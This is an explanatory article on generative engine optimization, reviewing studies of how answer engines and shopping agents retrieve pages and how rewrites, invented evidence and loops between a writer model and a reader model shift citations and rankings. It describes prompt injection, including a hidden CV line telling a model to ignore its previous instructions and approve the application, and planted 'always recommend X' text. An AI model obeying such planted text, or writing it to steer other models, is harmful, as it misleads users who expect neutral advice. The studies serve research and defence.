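# Writing content to sway language-model readers and shopping agents

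## How a page reaches a model and shapes its answer

Generative engine optimization (GEO) is the practice of changing web content so that AI search systems cite, rank or recommend it more often. These systems run on large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text to predict how a given text continues. An *answer engine*, such as ChatGPT with web search, Perplexity or Google's AI Overviews, retrieves web pages and uses a language model to write one answer from them. Researchers call this a "generative engine", a term from the 2023 paper that named GEO. A *shopping agent* is a language-model system that compares products and chooses or buys one for a user. Some organisations also use language models as *model graders*, which score or compare texts such as job applications.

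Suppose a user asks an answer engine to recommend a coffee machine. The model has no firsthand experience of the machines, so it relies on manufacturers' pages, shop listings, reviews and forum posts. Many of the people who wrote these earn money if it picks one machine over another. *Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same situation with an office chair. The user wants neutral advice, the platform wants to give a helpful answer, and the retailer wants sales, so it pays a GEO firm to get its chair into that answer.

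The *reader model* is the model that reads the pages and then cites, ranks, grades or buys. The seller may also use a language model, the *writer model*, to produce or revise the page. Text can then pass from one AI system to another with little human attention at either end. Research on GEO therefore bears on the broader question of how easily one AI system could write text that sways other systems.

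### From the question to the answer

An answer engine searches the web for only some questions. For the rest, the model answers from what it learned in training, and no web page can affect the answer at that moment. ChatGPT may search automatically when a question would benefit from current information, according to OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT*. Search rates vary widely between systems. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) tested several systems on the same 1,000 prompts and found that GPT searched for 14% of them and Claude for 83%.

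Whether a model searches the web depends as much on the question as on the system. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) examined 80 prompts from real users and found that ChatGPT searched for 18 of the 23 commercial ones but only 2 of the 55 informational ones. Phrasing also matters. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), Google showed an AI-written overview for 64.7% of queries phrased as questions and 9.5% of the rest. A request for a good coffee machine is therefore the kind of question that usually leads a model to search the web.

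When the engine searches, it rarely uses the user's own words. The model writes several related queries, a step that Google calls query fan-out. Google's guide for website owners, *Optimizing your website for generative AI features on Google Search* (2026), gives the example of a question about a lawn full of weeds, which may become separate searches for the best herbicides, for weed removal without chemicals and for prevention. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining GEO*, reports an analysis of 5 million such queries, in which ChatGPT issued 2.1 per prompt and added the word "best" to about 15% of them. Sellers normally don't see these queries and have to guess which ones their pages must match.

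The model's prior knowledge can also affect its answer. Rijo describes a consultant's examination of 27 ChatGPT conversations. In 21 of them, the first search named a brand that the user had not typed. Brands named in a search query appeared in the final answer 68.9% of the time, compared with 2.1% for brands that appeared only in the search results. The sample is small, and famous brands may do well for other reasons, but the results suggest that a well-known manufacturer can have an advantage before the model reads any pages.

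The next step is retrieval. The page must first be open to the engine. OpenAI asks site owners to admit its search crawler, and Google requires that a page be in its index and eligible to appear with a snippet. A fast program called a retriever then picks out candidates for each query. For example, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *SAGEO Arena*, built a complete test engine over 171,003 web documents. Their main retriever, BM25, scores a passage by the words it shares with the query and favours shorter documents. Other retrievers turn the query and passages into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and look for passages whose numbers are close to the query's.

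A slower and more thorough model, the reranker, then scores each candidate passage against the query and ranks them. The engine passes only the top passages to the language model, which in the Arena means the first ten. Kim and colleagues found that 5.8% of the pages they followed slipped from tenth place to eleventh after a rewrite, so the language model no longer received them.

The surviving passages go into the model's *context*, the text available to the model when it writes. The context also holds the operator's instructions and the user's question, and the model uses all of this to produce an answer with citations. In *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026), all 22,315 web addresses that ChatGPT cited had come up in its searches. But in the consultant's sample that Rijo describes, ChatGPT cited only 3.1% of 3,554 retrieved pages.

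A model can also cite a page without recommending the product it describes. *Ask Again* (2026) found that answers that used the same sources, and even the same search query, still listed different items. For example, an answer might take its descaling instructions from one manufacturer's page but recommend a rival's machine.

Sellers can also reach a shopping model through the product data they supply. OpenAI's *Shopping with ChatGPT Search* lists what ChatGPT considers when it selects products: data such as price and description from sellers and third parties, other third-party content, and responses the model generated before it considered any new search results. OpenAI does not verify the reviews and ratings. It says that product results are not ads, and that ChatGPT ranks the merchants offering a product by factors such as availability, price and quality. Large retailers already send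 their product data in directly. OpenAI's *Powering product discovery in ChatGPT* describes how people buying from Shopify shops can complete the purchase on the merchant's own store through a browser inside the app. A shopping agent with permission to buy would complete the purchase itself.

### Facts, sales talk and commands in one context

Once a page reaches a language model, its wording can affect the answer because the model does not separate instructions from data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C contrasts language models with databases. A database engine can keep commands and data strictly apart, so that nothing a stranger types into a form can run as a command. A language model receives everything as one sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words) and predicts the next one. In his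 example, a recruiter asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV that tells the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the application, and the model may do so.

A page about a coffee machine can contain a measured heating time, a boast that no serious coffee drinker would own anything else, and an instruction to rank the machine first. The model receives all three as the same kind of input. Developers train models to prioritize the developers' instructions, and they mark retrieved text as data. David C considers these measures useful but doubts that they will ever fully solve the problem, because they impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that has none.

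His argument concerns commands, but something similar holds for the less sharp distinction between a fact and a sales pitch. The architecture doesn't mark which sentences come from someone with money at stake, so the model has to infer this from text the interested party wrote. A model can therefore treat two pages about identical machines differently, and experiments are needed to measure how differently.

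### The chance that an answer cites a page

Martinez (2026), in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, a survey of 45 studies, puts the chain into a short formula:

Pr(cited) = Pr(search made) × Pr(retrieved | search) × Pr(cited | retrieved)

"Pr" means "probability" and the vertical bar means "given". The formula holds because each step depends on the one before. The engine retrieves nothing without a search, and the model cites only what the engine has retrieved. The following example applies the formula to a coffee machine's page.

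| Case | Search made | Retrieved, given a search | Cited, given retrieval | Cited overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original page | 0.42 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 1.3% |
| Rewrite that the model cites more readily | 0.42 | 0.10 | 0.42 | 1.8% |
| Same rewrite, but harder to retrieve | 0.42 | 0.07 | 0.42 | 1.2% |

The rewrite raises the chance of a citation by 40% once the page reaches the model. If it also lowers the chance of retrieval from 10% to 7%, the page is slightly less likely to be cited than before. The rewrite helps overall only if it reduces retrievals by less than about 29%. This threshold doesn't depend on how often the engine searches, because that factor multiplies every row equally.

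Only the figure for searches, 0.42, comes from data (the same number appears in the last factor by coincidence). Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann (2026), in *Don't Measure Once*, put 32 German questions to four answer engines from servers in Switzerland, up to ten times each, and 57.8% of the ChatGPT runs came back without a citation. They and Martinez both attribute this to ChatGPT not searching. That inference is reasonable but inexact. *What Drives AI Citations?* found that answers lacked citations in 83.1% of cases where a rerun of the question produced no search, and in 7.1% of cases where it did. Many of the study's questions also needed no search, such as the difference between a notebook and a laptop, so 0.42 is probably too low for a shopping question. With the 78% that *From Prompt to Recommendation* found for commercial prompts, the original page would reach 2.3%.

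The other figures are illustrative, but losses at retrieval occur in practice. Kim and colleagues rewrote the body text of pages using ten methods and then reran the whole search. On average, the share of pages retrieved in the top 20 fell by 9%, and the share cited in the final answer fell by 6%. With the method that expanded pages most, the share retrieved fell by 36%, because the long rewrites used new vocabulary that no longer matched the words of the query. It fell by only 2% when the retriever compared meanings. The 30% drop in the table is therefore towards the larger losses they measured, and it is most plausible where the engine relies on matching words.

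Most experiments on GEO cannot detect such a loss. They are *fixed-context tests*, in which researchers give the edited page directly to the model along with a few competitors, so the first two factors equal one by design. This is a sound way to isolate the effect of wording on the model. But Tannenbaum (2026) points out in *Scoring With the Engine* that even perfect knowledge of which pages a model prefers would not show how often a page gets cited, because two engines with identical preferences may give the model quite different pages. Tannenbaum, who works for a firm that monitors AI citations, compared four live engines on 15 commercial prompts, and in 84.9% of the pairings the two engines had no cited page in common. The audit recorded only citations, so it cannot show whether the engines differ at retrieval or afterwards. *Understanding ChatGPT Citations* (2026) has since examined the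 process more closely by tracing the queries that ChatGPT runs, the candidates it receives and the references it selects.

### What search engine optimization already did

Search engine optimization (SEO) has long addressed the middle factor, using keywords, titles, links from other sites and content that visitors value to get pages retrieved and ranked high in a list of links. Google says in its guide that this work still counts because its AI features draw on its ordinary ranking systems. It also says site owners don't need to write in a special way for AI, since its systems recognize synonyms and general meaning. Google has an interest in discouraging attempts to game its results, but its advice fits the finding that heavy rewriting can hurt a page before any model reads it.

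In classic search, the user looks down the list, sees which entries are labeled "sponsored", opens a few and compares them. An answer engine does the comparing itself, so GEO also has to make the seller's text persuasive to a model. The user may never see the pages the answer leaves out, whereas a page that slips in a search ranking usually stays on the list. An answer's citations are also less stable than a search ranking. Schulte and colleagues found that the sources cited for the same question on two consecutive days overlapped by only 34 to 42% on average.

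### Optimization and manipulation

Sellers write four kinds of text for this last step, and findings about one kind do not necessarily apply to the others. *Truthful rewriting* makes accurate information easier to find and use, for instance by moving a coffee machine's heating time from the manual to the top of the product page. *Persuasive rewriting* keeps to the product's real features but changes the tone, emphasis and framing. It might call the machine the obvious choice for busy mornings and move its loud pump to the last line. *Invented evidence* consists of made-up test results, reviews or expert endorsements. *Text addressed to the model* is meant to steer the reader model directly. The simplest form is a planted instruction, such as "always recommend X". Researchers have also built strategic text sequences, which are strings that an algorithm tunes until a model ranks the product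 first.

Wen and colleagues argue that malicious actors have the same objective as benign ones but drop the constraints of truth and verifiability. Martinez also places the difference in the constraints and turns them into four tests, all of which a text must pass. The facts and their qualifications must remain true. Statistics, reviews and references must be verifiable. The page must inform the user and contain no hidden commands to the model. The seller must disclose the commercial interest and must not invent claims to disparage competitors.

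Truthful rewriting will generally pass, provided the writer's interest is plain. Invented evidence fails the second test, and planted instructions fail the third. Persuasive rewriting is harder to judge, because a page about the coffee machine may be accurate, give only checkable numbers and contain no commands, yet still lead a model to prefer a machine that suits the user less well. Whether it fails the first test depends on how strictly one reads "qualifications", since the page still mentions the loud pump, but in a place where it counts for less.

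Disclosure helps less when a model reads a page than when a person does. Even if a seller fully discloses its interest on the page, the model's answer may omit it. A shopper who opens a manufacturer's website knows who wrote it, but may not know the source when a model restates a sentence from that website as part of its own advice. Wen and colleagues note that US consumer protection rules require clear labels on paid advertisements, while optimized text enters the answer as evidence and carries no label.

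## Rewriting pages so that answer engines cite them

The simplest way to try to influence a model that reads a page is to have another model rewrite the page. Aggarwal, Murahari and colleagues (2023) ran the first large experiment on this in *GEO* and reported visibility gains of "up to 40%". According to Martinez, people often repeat the figure as a general promise of ranking highly in ChatGPT. Later experiments have not shown the measurement to be wrong, but they greatly limit what one can conclude from it.

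### The 2023 experiment

Aggarwal and colleagues (KDD 2024) assembled GEO-bench, a set of 10,000 queries. It includes real Bing and Google searches, debate topics, Oxford essay questions, requests for simple explanations from a Reddit forum, and queries written by GPT-4. About 80% of the queries sought information and 10% concerned a transaction, so the set is a weak guide to shopping. The researchers saved the text of Google's top five results for each query and set aside 1,000 queries for the final test.

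The researchers gave the five texts to GPT-3.5-turbo, an early ChatGPT model, and told it to put a citation after every sentence. They sampled five answers because the output varies from run to run. They also picked one of the five pages at random and had the model rewrite it in nine ways. Three of the rewrites added quotations, statistics or references to outside sources. Another added more words from the query, an older SEO technique called keyword stuffing. The other five mainly changed the language, making it more fluent, simpler, more authoritative, more technical or richer in unusual words. The researchers then put each rewritten page back with the other four pages and had the model answer again.

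An answer engine's reply has no ranked list of links, so the researchers needed a new measure of visibility. Their main one, *position-adjusted word count*, credits a page with the words in the sentences that cite it, and gives early sentences more weight:

score of a page = Σ |s| × e^(−pos(s)/n) ÷ total words in the answer

The sum runs over the sentences s that cite the page. |s| is the number of words in the sentence, pos(s) is its place in the answer, and n is the number of sentences. When a sentence cites several pages, each gets an equal share of its words. The researchers then rescaled the pages' scores so that they add up to 100 for each answer.

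Suppose an answer about coffee machines has three sentences. The first has 10 words and cites page A, the second has 20 words and cites page B, and the third has 20 words and cites both A and C, which get credit for 10 words each. The sentences' weights are 0.717, 0.513 and 0.368. Page A therefore gets 10 × 0.717 + 10 × 0.368 = 10.8 weighted words, page B gets 20 × 0.513 = 10.3, and page C gets 10 × 0.368 = 3.7. Rescaled to total 100, the scores are 44 for A, 41 for B and 15 for C. On a plain word count, A and B would tie at 40. The adjustment is mild, since even in a long answer the last sentence has more than a third of the weight of the first.

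Five pages share 100 points, so an average page gets 20. The pages chosen for rewriting scored 19.3 beforehand. Adding quotations raised this to 27.2, statistics to 25.2, more fluent prose to 24.7 and cited sources to 24.6. An authoritative tone raised it to 21.3, which the researchers did not consider a significant improvement. Keyword stuffing lowered the score to 17.7. In a second set of results in the paper's appendix, pages with keyword stuffing scored 19.8, the same as the unedited pages there, so keyword stuffing probably had no effect.

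### What "up to 40%" means

The best-known result is a rise from 19.3 to 27.2, a gain of 7.9 points or 41%, for the best of nine methods on the more favourable of two measures. The other measure, "subjective impression", was GPT-3.5's rating of qualities such as a citation's relevance and influence, and the largest gain on it was 28%. GPT-3.5 rewrote the pages, read them and graded the outcome, so a bias toward its own style could have entered at each step.

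The 41% describes how much of an answer draws on a page the model has already been given. It doesn't mean 41% more readers, clicks or citations. It also doesn't mean the page is more likely to be retrieved, since the test used a fixed context and Aggarwal and colleagues did not examine how the rewrites affect search ranking.

Some of the gain may also come from invented evidence. In one of the paper's examples, the rewrite added "a staggering 70% increase in robotic involvement in the last decade" to an article about robots at work, and the article's visibility rose by 65.5%. In another, the rewrite added a reference to a survey by an "International Chocolate Consumption Research Group" to a sentence about Swiss chocolate consumption, and visibility rose by 132.4%. Martinez points out that the experiment did not strictly require such additions to be true. It therefore cannot show whether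 the model favoured evidence or just sentences that looked like evidence.

Aggarwal and colleagues also tested the rewrites on Perplexity, with 200 queries. They uploaded the pages as files because the service did not let them specify web addresses, so this test also left out retrieval. Adding quotations raised the word-count score from 24.1 to 29.1, about half the relative gain in the main experiment. Citing sources raised it to 26.8 but lowered the subjective rating from 24.7 to 19.0.

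Another pair of figures from the paper invites a misreading. Adding references raised the visibility of pages that Google ranked fifth by 115.1% and lowered that of pages ranked first by 30.3%. One might conclude that a leading page should avoid citing its sources. But for this test the researchers rewrote all five pages at once. The pages share a fixed total, so a large gain for some has to come out of the others, and the first page may have lost ground only because its rivals improved. Percentages also exaggerate the contrast. A page that climbs from 10 points to 21.5 gains 115%, while a page that gives up the same 11.5 points from a start of 38 loses 30%. (These starting points are illustrative.)

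Aggarwal and colleagues read the result as good news for small publishers, who could use GEO to compete with large companies. That may be true for pages in Google's top five, which already outrank almost every other page on the subject, but the experiment did not include lower-ranked pages.

### A wider test finds much less

*C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested eight of the nine rewrites on a broader range of material: Amazon products, video games, books, general web questions, news and debates. The tests covered more than 1,900 queries and 16,000 documents. GPT-4o-mini rewrote the pages and answered the queries, and Claude 3.5 Haiku served as a second reader model. The researchers measured how many places earlier an answer cited a page after the rewrite, instead of counting words.

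They also added two methods. "Content improvement" combined the individual rewrites and improved the layout. "LLM guidance" left the page intact and put a short structured summary at the top.

The researchers found a statistically significant improvement in only 3 of 54 combinations of method and domain, and none of the three involved a rewrite from the 2023 paper. The summary moved retail products up by 0.36 places on average and video games by 0.24, and content improvement moved retail products up by 0.18. Results for individual products varied, and the summary left 61% of retail products where they were, raised 26.2% and lowered 12.8%. No method helped significantly on questions that asked for information, or on any questions when Haiku was the reader. With Haiku, every method lowered the average place of retail products, but the statistical test checked only for improvements, so it does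 not show whether these losses were more than chance.

Puerto and colleagues then kept the text the same and changed its position in the model's context. Putting a retail product first among the ten moved its citation up by 2.77 places with GPT-4o-mini, nearly eight times the effect of the best rewrite. Being first helped in all six domains and with both models. The researchers conclude that ordinary SEO matters more than rewriting for the model. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of SEO, because the experiment guaranteed first place, while SEO only improves a page's chance of ranking high.

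They also varied how many of the competing pages used the same method, from one in ten to all ten. The average gain per adopter shrank steadily and approached zero at full adoption. The end point was largely expected, since ten pages cannot all overtake one another, but the steady decline is a finding. It is awkward for sellers because early adopters gain and their rivals have a reason to follow, until everyone has paid for a rewrite that brings no average gain. Individual pages can still win or lose, as the fifth-ranked and first-ranked pages did in 2023.

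### Putting retrieval back

The 2023 and 2025 experiments were both fixed-context tests. Kim and colleagues instead made the rewritten pages compete again for their place in the context. After rewrites of the body text, the share of pages cited fell from 50% to 47%, which is the 6% drop described earlier. None of the ten methods raised the share. Making the prose more fluent lowered it by about 1%, and AutoGEO, which learns rewriting rules from an engine's preferences, lowered it by 22%.

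The rewrites hurt retrieval by introducing new vocabulary, such as "alimentary routines" for "eating" and "somnolence" for "sleeping". The reranker caused a further loss, and 16% of the pages no longer made the top ten. In individual cases, Kim and colleagues found that pages ranked lower if a rewrite moved the direct answer to a later paragraph, even when the answer was unchanged.

However, the design made a loss at this stage almost certain, because Kim and colleagues chose only pages already in the reranker's top ten. A rewrite could push one of these pages out, but the sample contained no lower-ranked pages that a rewrite might have brought in. The experiment is therefore better evidence of the risk to a page that already ranks well than of what a lower-ranked page could gain.

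Some edits do help. When the researchers edited only the title, description, headings and machine-readable labels, the share of pages retrieved in the top 20 rose from 58% to 71%. The share cited rose only from 50% to 52%, because the reranker still dropped many of the pages. A method they designed for all the stages raised the share cited to 58%. It put key names and numbers in the title and headings, opened the body with the main claim, and didn't change text that was already clear.

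The losses also weren't limited to one reader model. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 replaced GPT-5-mini, body rewrites lowered the share of pages cited from 77% to 68%.

### How all three results can be true

Eight of the original rewrites appear in all three experiments, and the table gives the change each one produced. For Puerto and colleagues, it shows the results for general web questions, the domain most like the 2023 test.

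| Rewrite | Share of the answer's text (Aggarwal and colleagues) | Places gained in citation order (Puerto and colleagues) | Share of pages cited after a full search (Kim and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotations | +41% | 0.00 | −7% |
| Statistics | +31% | −0.53 | −4% |
| Fluent prose | +28% | +0.03 | −1% |
| Cited sources | +27% | +0.03 | −4% |
| Technical terms | +18% | +0.01 | −6% |
| Simple language | +14% | +0.02 | −4% |
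| Authoritative tone | +10% | −0.04 | −3% |
| Unusual words | +6% | −0.07 | −8% |

The first two columns differ partly because a page can fill more of an answer without moving up in it. In the coffee machine example, suppose a rewrite adds a quotation to page B, and the model spends 30 words on B instead of 20. B's score rises from 41 to 51, or about 24%, but the answer still cites it second. Adding quotable material gives the model more to write about, so it probably affects length more than order.

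Puerto and colleagues also attribute the difference to the measures, but they overstate the case in saying that the 2023 gains generally shrink when position is taken into account. Adding quotations raised the plain word count from 19.5 to 27.8 and the position-adjusted score from 19.3 to 27.2, almost the same gain. The adjustment is too weak to turn a word count into a measure of order. The studies also used different reader models and prompts, and nobody has separated their effects from that of the measure.

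The last column differs from the first because it also counts the pages lost at retrieval and reranking. A rough calculation from Kim and colleagues' averages suggests that rewritten pages did slightly better once they reached the model, as the 2023 result would predict. Before the rewrites, all the chosen pages reached the model, and it cited 50% of them. Afterwards, 84% reached the model, and it cited 47% of all the chosen pages, which is 56% of those it received.

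That check is suggestive at best. The pages that dropped out were probably weaker to begin with, so the remaining pages would have been cited at a higher rate even without a rewrite. If the model had originally cited only 19% of the pages that later dropped out, that would account for the whole difference.

Methods are harder still to compare because they differ in what they may change. In *Humanity's Last Choice*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that GEO benchmarks often fail to separate a method's quality from its freedom to edit. A method that may add new statistics has an advantage over one that may only rephrase, regardless of how skilled the model behind it is. They propose that every test state which part of a page a method may change, what kind of edit it may make, and which cue the edit is meant to strengthen.

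### What reader models respond to

In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) gave models real web pages that disagreed on a question, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They scored each page by how often the model's answer agreed with it. Relevance to the question mattered much more than style. References, a confident tone and richer information, which might persuade a careful human reader, had a neutral to negative effect. The models are now old, but cited sources and an authoritative tone also had little effect in the later tests.

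*What Gets Cited* (Vishwakarma, Kumar and Jamidar, 2026) isolated individual features more strictly. The researchers replaced the brands in 100 product reviews with fictional names and had GPT-4o write pairs of versions that differed in one of 18 features. Six reader models received one pair at a time and answered a question with citations. For 17 of the features, every pair appeared in both orders to separate the effect of position from that of content. The eighteenth feature was the order itself. The researchers ran 252,000 trials and recorded which version the model cited first.

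They report the results as odds ratios, adjusted for order. A value of 1 means no preference, and 5 means odds of five to one in favour of the supposedly stronger version. The table gives the lowest and highest values among the six models.

| Comparison | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Listed first or second | 1,795 | over 10,000 |
| On topic or about unrelated products | 221 | over 10,000 |
| Recent date or old date | 14 | over 10,000 |
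| Price given or missing | 6.3 | over 10,000 |
| Query's key terms present or missing | 6.0 | 40 |
| Confident or heavily hedged | 2.7 | 754 |
| Neutral or promotional | 1.3 | 362 |
| Clear sections or dense paragraphs | 0.8 | 1.7 |

Values over 10,000 mean that one version won almost every time. The statistical fit was unstable for several entries, including the 362, but the broad order is clear enough. Position in the context and relevance matter most, concrete facts such as price come next, and layout barely matters. Vishwakarma and colleagues describe topic, position, price and date as "gatekeepers" with odds ratios above 100 in all six models. Their figures support this for topic and position, but the odds ratios for price are between 6 and 36 in four of the six models.

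The relevance test was also easy, because the losing page discussed the wrong products. The row on key terms is closer to a choice a seller faces. In that test, the competing pages covered the same product, and the page that used the question's words won in every model, by a smaller but still considerable margin.

The models strongly preferred a page dated 2026 to one dated 2019, but most only modestly preferred the 2026 page to an undated one, and only slightly preferred the undated page to the 2019 one. They seem to weigh dates mainly when both pages have one. The pages were otherwise identical, so a seller could gain an advantage by changing only the date.

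The result on confidence appears to contradict Wan, Wallace and Klein, but Vishwakarma and colleagues compared ordinary assertive prose with extremely hedged sentences, such as one saying that a vacuum cleaner "might possibly deliver cleaning". Their experiment shows that extreme hedging hurts a page, but not that extra confidence helps it. Promotional language brought no benefit in any model, and most models slightly favoured the neutral version.

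Observational data also suggest that relevance matters. Moore and Dunne (2026), in *What Drives Citations in Production Large Language Models?*, collected about two million citations from four commercial engines and examined some 10,000 of the cited pages. They work for Discovered Labs, a company that runs a benchmarking platform for AI citations. Pages that shared more words with the full set of questions for their company had more citations, and an increase of one standard deviation in overlap was associated with about 30% more. Items from the usual GEO checklist did poorly. A section of frequently asked questions had a small positive association with citations, and page speed had none once the researchers compared pages within the same website. These data cannot show that adding words causes citations, because a page that shares many words with a question is usually about the same topic,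 and engines may cite it for that reason.

Relevance also helps explain why the general rewrites achieved so little. All of them except keyword stuffing followed a fixed recipe that ignored the question. Such a rewrite can make a coffee machine's page more fluent or quotable without covering noise, which the next shopper may ask about. Kim and colleagues found that rewritten pages lost visibility when the researchers rephrased the original query, and lost the most when the new version was more abstract. The rewrites had tied the pages more closely to their own vocabulary rather than to the various ways people might ask. The writer model in these experiments also received no feedback on what the reader model preferred, so it followed general ideas about good web writing, most of which had little effect.

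## Letting one model search for wording another model prefers

A reader model can easily supply the missing feedback. The writer model proposes a text, the reader model ranks or cites it among its competitors, and the writer model uses the result to draft the next one. For the coffee machine, one draft might open with the heating time and another with the ten-year guarantee. If the reader model ranks the machine fourth with one draft and second with the other, the writer model keeps the better opening and varies something else, and the seller doesn't need to know why that opening worked.

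The loop needs only *query access*, meaning the seller can send inputs to a model and see its outputs, but not its internals. With an open model, a search can also use gradients, which show how small changes to the text would shift the output. Bagga, Farias and colleagues (2025) point out in *E-GEO* that this makes answer engines easier to probe than classic search engines. Google keeps its ranking function private, but anyone can pay to use a language model like the one behind an answer engine and test wording on it. This stand-in lacks the engine's retrieval, so the experiments below are all fixed-context tests.

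A loop can revise a single page or general instructions that the writer applies to any page. A single page can fit one question and one set of rivals very closely, while general instructions have to work for new products and questions. However, the seller needs to run the search for general instructions only once.

### Rules learned from an engine's choices

Wu, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively*, built AutoGEO, the system that later lowered citations in Kim and colleagues' full-search test. AutoGEO starts from choices an engine has already made. For each of several thousand questions, a language model wrote an answer from five retrieved pages. The researchers picked out the page that contributed most to the answer and the one that contributed least, and had Gemini models carry out four steps:

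1. Explain why the engine probably preferred the page it used more.
2. Turn the explanation into general rules for a good source.
3. Merge the many overlapping rules into a short list.
4. Remove any reference to the user's question.

The last step deletes rules such as "directly answer the user's question" so that the remaining rules apply to any page. The remaining rules therefore omit relevance to the question, one of the strongest influences in the experiments that isolated single features. For research questions, the rules include stating the conclusion first, covering the whole topic, explaining causes, citing credible sources and keeping a neutral tone. For shopping questions, the rules also include giving pros and cons, step-by-step advice and details such as model numbers.

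These rules are a model's guesses about another model's behaviour. The prompt for the explanations already listed directness, completeness, structure and conciseness as possible reasons, and such qualities appear among the rules. Wu and colleagues found that the rules for Gemini, GPT and Claude engines overlapped by 79 to 84%, but Gemini models wrote the explanations for all three, so some of the overlap may come from the explainer.

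The better test is whether the rules work. *AutoGEO API* puts them into a prompt for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which rewrites the page. *AutoGEO Mini* uses Qwen3-1.7B, a much smaller model that the researchers trained to rewrite pages in the same way. The table gives the position-adjusted word count when Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote the answers.

| Questions | Unedited page | Best 2023 rewrite (fluent prose) | AutoGEO Mini | AutoGEO API |
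|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research questions | 20.2 | 27.8 | 38.5 | 43.8 |
| GEO-bench | 19.4 | 23.7 | 27.1 | 34.9 |
| Shopping | 18.3 | 23.0 | 25.3 | 34.1 |

The paper's headline figure, an average improvement of 35.99%, compares the two versions of AutoGEO with the fluency rewrite, not with the unedited page. Gains depended heavily on which model read the page. With Claude 3 Haiku, AutoGEO API raised the score on shopping questions only from 20.7 to 23.5.

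Gemini 2.5 Pro also wrote the older rewrites in this comparison, so AutoGEO API's lead over them comes from its instructions, not a stronger writer. But besides the rules, the prompt included an instruction to maximize the page's visibility in the answer and permission to use "any other effective techniques". Some of the gain may come from this freedom to edit rather than the rules, which is the problem that Wen, Liu and colleagues raised.

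AutoGEO API doesn't test its own rewrites, so it gets no feedback after the rules are written. AutoGEO Mini was trained on feedback about its rewrites. The small model first learned to imitate 4,976 rewrites by Gemini 2.5 Pro, all of which had raised the page's visibility. It then wrote eight versions of each page, and each version was rewarded for visibility, for the share of rules it followed and for agreement with the original. Training made the versions with higher rewards more likely. On research questions, most of the gain came from imitation, which raised the score from 18.3 to 35.7, while the reward stage added 2.8 points. The same kind of training could reward sales instead of citations.

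One graphics processor was enough for the imitation stage of training AutoGEO Mini, and two were enough for the reward stage. Wu and colleagues estimate that, once trained, the model costs about 0.7% as much to run as AutoGEO API.

To protect the facts, they kept only training examples that retained more than 80% of the original's key points and contradicted none. The reward for agreement uses the same two measures. These checks catch facts the rewrite drops or contradicts, but not facts it adds. In one of the paper's examples, the original paragraph introduced a list of speech topics on euthanasia. AutoGEO API turned it into a definition of euthanasia and a summary of the arguments for and against, neither of which was in the original.

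Wu and colleagues also graded the engine's answers and found that the answers' quality mostly held up, which is why they call the method "cooperative". One grade measures whether the cited page supports the claim in the answer, so an answer that repeats an invented statistic and cites the page where it first appeared would pass.

A later test suggests the benefit depends on whether a person or a model wrote the original page. In *Think Before Writing*, Liu and Xu (2026) applied AutoGEO to pages written by people and raised their visibility from 18.7 to 22.9, the largest gain among ten methods. On advertising pages that a model had written, AutoGEO lowered visibility from 13.3 to 11.2 with GPT-4o-mini as the reader, and it also lowered visibility with two other readers. They suggest that model-written pages are already fluent, so further editing makes them redundant and less natural. If that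 is right, sellers will gain less from such rewriting as more of them use models to write their pages.

### Optimizing the instruction instead of the page

Bagga and colleagues applied the loop to shopping. They took posts from a Reddit forum about durable products, had language models turn them into 13,746 requests to a shopping assistant, and matched each request with ten Amazon listings. The writer model revised one randomly chosen listing without seeing the request. A reader model ranked all ten listings before and after the change, and the researchers counted how many places the revised listing gained. They used five reader models: GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 4 Maverick.

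They first had GPT-4.1 follow fifteen fixed instructions, many of them drawn from common GEO advice. Averaged over the five readers, eleven of the fifteen moved products down. An authoritative tone lowered products by 0.64 places and advertising language by 1.82. Turning the listing into a short story, which the researchers intended to fail, lowered them by 4.36. The best instruction, to format the text like a language model's output, raised them by 0.14. A single sentence asking for a description that a language model would rank higher made almost no difference (−0.03).

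The loop then revised the instructions themselves. In each round, GPT-4.1 rewrote 100 listings, and four reader models ranked them. A second copy of GPT-4.1 received the results and the record of earlier attempts, then proposed a new instruction intended to improve rankings from the least favourable reader without worsening those from the most favourable. After 20 rounds, the researchers kept the instruction that had done best on 500 other listings. They left GPT-5 and Claude out of the search to test whether the instruction would work on new readers.

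The revised instruction beat its starting point in 63 of 75 combinations of instruction and reader. Much of this improvement came from instructions that had started out poorly. The short-story instruction improved by about four places but still did worse than leaving the listing alone, and so did five other revised instructions. Compared with leaving the listing alone, the best revised instruction gained 0.29 places on average. With GPT-5 as the reader, none gained more than 0.11 places.

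With only the one-sentence request, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced rewrites that gained 0.56 and 0.57 places, about twice as much as GPT-4.1 achieved with the best optimized instruction. A seller may therefore do better by switching to a stronger model than by running thousands of trials with a weaker one.

The fifteen instructions grew much more alike during the search. The revised versions typically told the writer to:

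- aim openly for a high search ranking
- anticipate how buyers phrase their requests, and include keywords and synonyms without repeating them unnaturally
- open with a summary, then use headings and short bullet points
- describe uses for the product and answer likely questions
- keep to the facts of the original listing.

In one example, a rewritten listing for shoe insoles recommends them for nurses and shop workers and includes a question they might ask, "What are the best insoles for standing all day?" The request came from someone who worked in a hospital. The writer had not seen the request, but had covered enough likely buyers to match it.

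Bagga and colleagues see the convergence as evidence of a shared strategy that transfers between readers. But GPT-4.1 proposed all the revisions, so the convergence may also reflect the kind of search copy it tends to recommend. The shared features did not guarantee success either, since six of the fifteen revised instructions still moved products down on average.

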